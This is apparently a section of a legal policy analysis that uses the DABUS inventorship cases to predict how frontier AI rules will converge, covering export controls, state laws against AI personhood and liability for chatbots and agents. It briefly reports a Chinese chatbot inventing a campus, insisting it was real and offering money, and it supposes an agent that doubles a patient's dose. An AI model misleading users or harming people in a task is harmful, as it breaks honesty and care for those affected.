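Governments also see frontier models as strategic assets, which works against convergence. The American order of June 2026 presents cybersecurity and the country's "global AI dominance" as joint aims. Its test covers hacking ability, and the reported exemption for American open models protects an industry that competes with Chinese developers. Given these aims, the United States has little reason to match the EU's framework, which also covers risks such as loss of control.

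Export controls can make the rules diverge further because they treat people differently by nationality. The June order to Anthropic shows how quickly foreign customers can lose access. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day and promoted it as free of borders, and that a leading Japanese lab advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". They argue that denying access drives customers to Chinese models. The timing is consistent with this, but a model can't be developed in a day, so the order probably affected the marketing more than the models.

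The same policy conflicts with a US program to sell complete AI systems to allies, which offers faster export licenses and help with credit. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign buyers will hesitate if they think the US government could disable what they buy. The interest in export sales could push American policy back toward openness, though not necessarily toward European rules.

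China is making a similar trade-off. Its October draft would restrict some AI exports but exempt published technology, which protects the open models that have won China foreign users. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that, to build up Chinese suppliers, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying an American chip better than the domestic ones available to them. Both governments are accepting some disadvantage to their own companies to depend less on each other.

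Rivalry may also create direct conflicts between rules. The AI Office can now require access to models sold in Europe. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could have to choose between violating that framework and being fined by the EU for refusing access.

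## What the inventorship cases predict for frontier AI rules

Frontier AI rules already differ widely in their thresholds, deadlines and fines. Someone who expects them to grow alike anyway could argue from the DABUS cases as follows:

1. Many legal systems received the same question about AI and gave the same answer.
2. Causes that those systems share explain the agreement.
3. The same causes act on rules for frontier AI.
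4. So those rules will converge.

The argument's later premises are weaker. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that accepted or refused a machine inventor, sixteen refused, which supports the premise that jurisdictions reach a common answer. But they disagree on which human an applicant can name instead. Most choices in a frontier AI law are more like the question of which human to name, because they are matters of degree, such as how much computing power should trigger a duty or how many days a company has to report an incident.

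The premise about shared causes is probably true, but those causes explain why patent systems already agreed before Thaler filed his applications. They don't show what would lead countries that start with different rules to converge.

The premise about frontier AI is the weakest. The stakes are high, and frontier laws have no inherited structure like the rules on who owns an invention, since the EU's statute dates only from 2024. Imitation does carry over, and so does the idea that a machine cannot hold rights or duties, because every frontier law so far places its duties on people or companies rather than on the model.

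### Judges, legislators and borders

A judge has to decide the case in front of her, and an old statute leaves her few possible answers. Thaler's main request had only two possible answers. Legislators can wait, write any number they like into a law and change it the following year. Their laws can therefore differ more than judgments do, but can also match more exactly, because legislators can copy a text word for word.

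Even copied laws can have different effects. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that share the structure of an Oregon law. All but one exempt chatbots inside another service, so a company with such a chatbot could have duties in Oregon but none in most of the other states.

A patent also applies only in the country that grants it. South Africa's grant to Thaler changed nothing for a manufacturer in Germany, so other governments had no reason to object to it or to coordinate. A dangerous AI model can do harm abroad within minutes, which gives governments a reason to coordinate but also tempts each of them to let others bear the burden of strict rules. The patent cases cannot show which motive will prevail, because neither was present in them.

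Countries gave up almost nothing by refusing Thaler's applications. But adopting another country's safety rules could make a domestic developer lose its lead, and governments that treat frontier models as strategic assets will weigh that risk.

### Three readings of the cases

Patent systems with different wording and histories kept requiring a human inventor, though no treaty obliged them to. When one Australian judge departed from this pattern, his colleagues reversed him within nine months. These courts were preserving a long-standing rule, and none exists for computing thresholds. Their agreement without coordination is therefore weak evidence that deliberate coordination would achieve even more for frontier AI rules.

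More of the evidence fits a pattern in which jurisdictions share a principle but differ on its details. Germany and the EPO agreed that the inventor must be human but disagreed about one sentence on a form. Frontier AI laws seem to follow the same pattern, since New York, California and the EU all want developers to report serious incidents but set different deadlines. However, almost any two laws share a principle if it is stated broadly enough, so this reading is useful only if it predicts where the laws will differ.

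The inventorship cases are probably little help in predicting the thresholds and fines in frontier AI rules. Different people make those rules, with different instruments, and elections, export policy and accidents will probably matter more than anything a patent judge wrote. The cases are likely more useful for predicting who can hold a legal duty and how officials will treat the papers a company files, because courts, registries and agencies will handle both matters, as they did for Thaler.

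### Four predictions

The predictions below keep to those two matters. The percentages are rough judgments for the period to the end of 2030.

| Prediction | Reason | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The main jurisdictions will refuse to treat AI as a holder of rights or duties | Courts refused DABUS even when they assumed it had invented something; legislators want a person or company to answer for harm | High (90%) | A national statute or top court lets an AI system own property or owe damages in its own name |
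| (b) They will differ on which human or company answers for an AI's act | The question is one of degree, and each country answers it from its own liability law | High (90%) | The EU, the United States and China hold the same party liable, by the same standard, on similar facts |
| (c) Regimes that accept filings without review will produce outliers | Nobody has to think about an unusual entry before accepting it | Moderate (65%) | Unusual entries turn out to be no more common in those regimes than in ones that review filings |
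| (d) Officials will judge one developer document differently under different procedures | Germany accepted a sentence that the EPO refused | Fairly high (75%) | Regulators with different procedures repeatedly reach the same view of the same document |

Enough law already exists to check the first two predictions. A prediction that fits existing law has passed an easier test than one that comes true later, so these checks can count against the predictions more than they can confirm them.

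### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone further than the patent courts and ruled out AI personhood in general. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Four became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The paper calls all four bans, which overstates what two of them do.

Idaho's law says that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah's forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that North Dakota's legislators took the prohibition out of their bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law of April 2026 is also a definition, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarizes as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state code. A definition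 affects how judges read existing statutes, but it does not stop officials from recognizing an AI as a person on some other basis.

The votes support prediction (a). Tennessee's House approved the change 93 to 2 and its Senate 26 to 6, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Support comes from more than one party. Conservatives sponsored the bills in Idaho and Utah, but James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democrat is behind the proposal in Kentucky.

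The twelve states' decisions were far from independent. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all contain the same list of eleven excluded categories, copied from Utah's law. The Washington sponsor introduced his bill, which lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects, three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights. The Idaho sponsor had warned of orangutans with legal rights and a tree that owns itself. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing a study of the bills, reports that the bills met virtually no organized opposition. The votes show that few legislators support AI personhood, but many legislators may hardly have considered it.

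Legal theory doesn't require this result either. Liebman explains that on the dominant theory of legal personhood, a person is anything the law gives rights or duties to, which is how companies, ships and cities qualify. A legislature could add AI systems to that group. Prediction (a) is therefore a claim about what legislators will want, and their main stated reason is liability. Oklahoma's sponsor said he wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

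Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, because the law could then hold them to account for what they do. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might deter it even if it feels nothing. A 2017 European Parliament resolution, cited in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for robots, but the EU never created one.

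The deterrence argument assumes that an AI person would have something to lose. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives an economist's objection. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread risky work over many of them and leave very little money in each. Minimum capital rules would not help much, because the owner could keep splitting the work among more entities. If the entities all ran on one model, a single defect could make them all cause harm at once, and the money set aside in each would cover little of the victims' losses.

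Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI personhood altogether and devote part of their argument to machine-run corporations. Such corporations may be the easiest way around prediction (a). AI Frontiers points out that the state laws do not address whether an AI system may run a company. The company would hold the rights and duties, as companies do now, while the system made the decisions. Prediction (a) would still be formally correct, but it would matter much less in practice.

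### Who answers for what an AI does

Courts in Canada and China have both refused to treat a chatbot as a separate legal person. The company in the Canadian case had to pay for what its chatbot said, but the company in the Chinese case did not.

In the Canadian case, Jake Moffatt bought a full-price ticket after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about getting a reduced fare. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate entity, and rejected that claim. It held the airline responsible for the chatbot because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

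In China, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university. It described a nonexistent campus, insisted it was real, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court found no binding promise, because an AI system has no civil status in Chinese law and so could not make one itself. The chatbot was not the developer's agent or messenger, and nobody could reasonably rely on its offer.

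The facts explain part of the contrast. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, and Moffatt lost money. The chatbot Liang used described somebody else's campus, and Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the false information did not affect his later decisions. A Chinese court might well hold an airline to a fare that its chatbot quoted. Still, as prediction (b) would suggest, denying the machine legal status did not determine who had to pay.

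The Hangzhou court also classed generative AI as a service, so an injured user has to prove that the provider was at fault. It reasoned that AI output has no stable quality that anyone could inspect, and that strict liability would hold back innovation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive instead treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault.

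Suppose a company sells, under its own brand, an AI agent that manages patients' medicines. The agent doubles one patient's dose, which puts her in hospital, and orders €5,000 of drugs that nobody needs. In the EU, she could claim for the injury by showing that the agent was defective. The directive would not cover the €5,000, because it applies to harm to people but not to lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The same article reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. In China, the patient would have to prove fault, although the Hangzhou court said that healthcare services must meet a higher standard of care. US courts have not yet settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else.

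American law also assigns responsibility for harm involving AI to different parties in different fields. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Tesla driver who was held responsible for a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged and pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. When a hiring tool discriminates, the employer is responsible, even if an outside vendor built the tool.

The directive is a good test of harmonization, since it gives 27 countries a single text and, with some exceptions, forbids national rules that are "more stringent or less stringent". The countries must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), product liability lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that three had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

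National versions already differ. Under the directive, a judge may presume that a product was defective if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, which arguably makes the presumption easier to obtain. The directive also lets countries deny manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product, and Finland will do so. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to choose courts based on these differences. They defend manufacturers and have an interest in raising concern, but the differences they list are specific. They also expect most of the late countries to copy the directive almost word for word, so fragmentation here is limited.

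In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading center-right member said that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants liability to extend to testing and development, which would cover incidents like the 2026 break-ins. Until the EU passes such a law, claims outside the Product Liability Directive depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

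Prediction (b) therefore looks right so far, but it was easy to make because countries disagreed about who pays for accidents long before AI.

### Treating human and machine contributions alike

Mukherjee and Chang think courts are asking the wrong question in patent, copyright and liability cases. Modern agents and their users adapt to each other, so in many cases nobody can tell who contributed which part of a result. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability". Where reasonable records cannot separate the contributions, they propose that the law treat human and machine work as equivalent and give the rights and responsibilities to people. The machine would get no rights, so the proposal is compatible with prediction (a).

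In patent law, the inventor would be the human who organized the AI-assisted work, verified the result and put it into practice or into a patent application, even if the AI system supplied the key idea. That person would have to tell the patent office about the AI's part. Copyright law would presume that a person was the author if they kept records of prompts and edits and approved the final work. For harm in high-risk fields, developers might be strictly liable and the organizations that use their systems would carry more of the burden, though careful testing and monitoring would reduce liability. For smaller and more common harms, the paper suggests compensation funds like the US fund for vaccine injuries.

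The proposal would have helped many inventors who use AI. It would not clearly have helped Thaler, because a defendant in a copyright case could defeat the presumption with evidence that the machine worked entirely alone, which is what Thaler always said. That exception would also make courts ask how the work originated, which the proposal is meant to avoid. "Organizing" the work is also a matter of degree. A researcher who gives an agent one broad goal and tests the results has done some organizing, but judges in different countries could disagree about whether it was enough. The paper concentrates on American law and leaves the comparison with civil law systems open.

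If several countries adopted the proposal, they would probably agree more often in easy cases. In liability cases, they would still have to divide the cost between the developer and the company that used the agent.

### Unreviewed filings and documents with two readers

Prediction (c) is based on South Africa's patent office and Canada's copyright register, which each accepted a machine as an inventor or author for no known reason. A frontier developer in California publishes its safety framework without prior approval, so an inadequate one could stand for years if nobody challenged it. Company registers are another likely source of outliers. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office as reasons for the state's law. If a company named an AI system as its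 director on an online form, one registry might reject the form while another automatically issued a certificate.

Confidence is only moderate because the DABUS cases include few such acceptances and a regulator embarrassed by one can start checking. Saudi Arabia accepted Thaler's application and later refused it.

Prediction (d) would apply if a developer wrote in its safety framework that it runs its full set of dangerous-capability tests after a model's main training run ends. In California, the developer would have to publish and follow the framework, and the sentence might cause no trouble. The European Commission holds that a provider must manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run, so its officials could read the same sentence as admitting a breach. Thaler had the same problem with his statement that he caused DABUS to generate the invention. The developer could avoid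 this by writing a separate document for each regulator, but the documents might contradict each other, as Thaler's form and addendum did.

A shared technical standard, or an agreement between regulators to accept one another's reviews, would make this prediction less likely to come true.

### Whether a lenient country could attract developers

South Africa's acceptance of DABUS gave applicants no advantage comparable to a tax haven's. A company can use a tax haven by moving its profits on paper while its customers stay where they are, but an inventor who wants protection in Germany still has to satisfy German rules. Anyone who can plausibly name a human gets the same South African patent by doing so. An applicant who names only a machine could also lose the earlier filing date in the United States. There is no sign that other applicants followed Thaler to South Africa.

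For a similar reason, developers can't easily escape many frontier AI rules by moving. The EU and China base their duties on where a company offers its models or services, so a developer that moved to a lenient country would still have to comply or give up those markets.

Rules that depend on where work happens are easier to avoid. Copyright law on training is one example, as Getty found when it had to drop its British training claim. Rules on models used only inside a company are a more serious example, because the developer doesn't need access to foreign markets. A lenient country with enough electricity and chips could host that work, and an accident there could still harm people elsewhere. Few countries could host it soon, because large data centers are slow to build and the United States restricts exports of the best chips. No frontier developer is known to have moved to avoid frontier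 AI rules.

AI personhood could produce something closer to a tax haven. Countries generally recognize companies formed abroad, so if one country gave AI entities limited liability, owners could create entities there, with the thin funding that Zucca describes, and use them elsewhere. Utah's law seems to guard against this, because it forbids officials to grant or recognize AI personhood. Idaho's law refers only to granting it, which leaves more room for entities created in another state or country.
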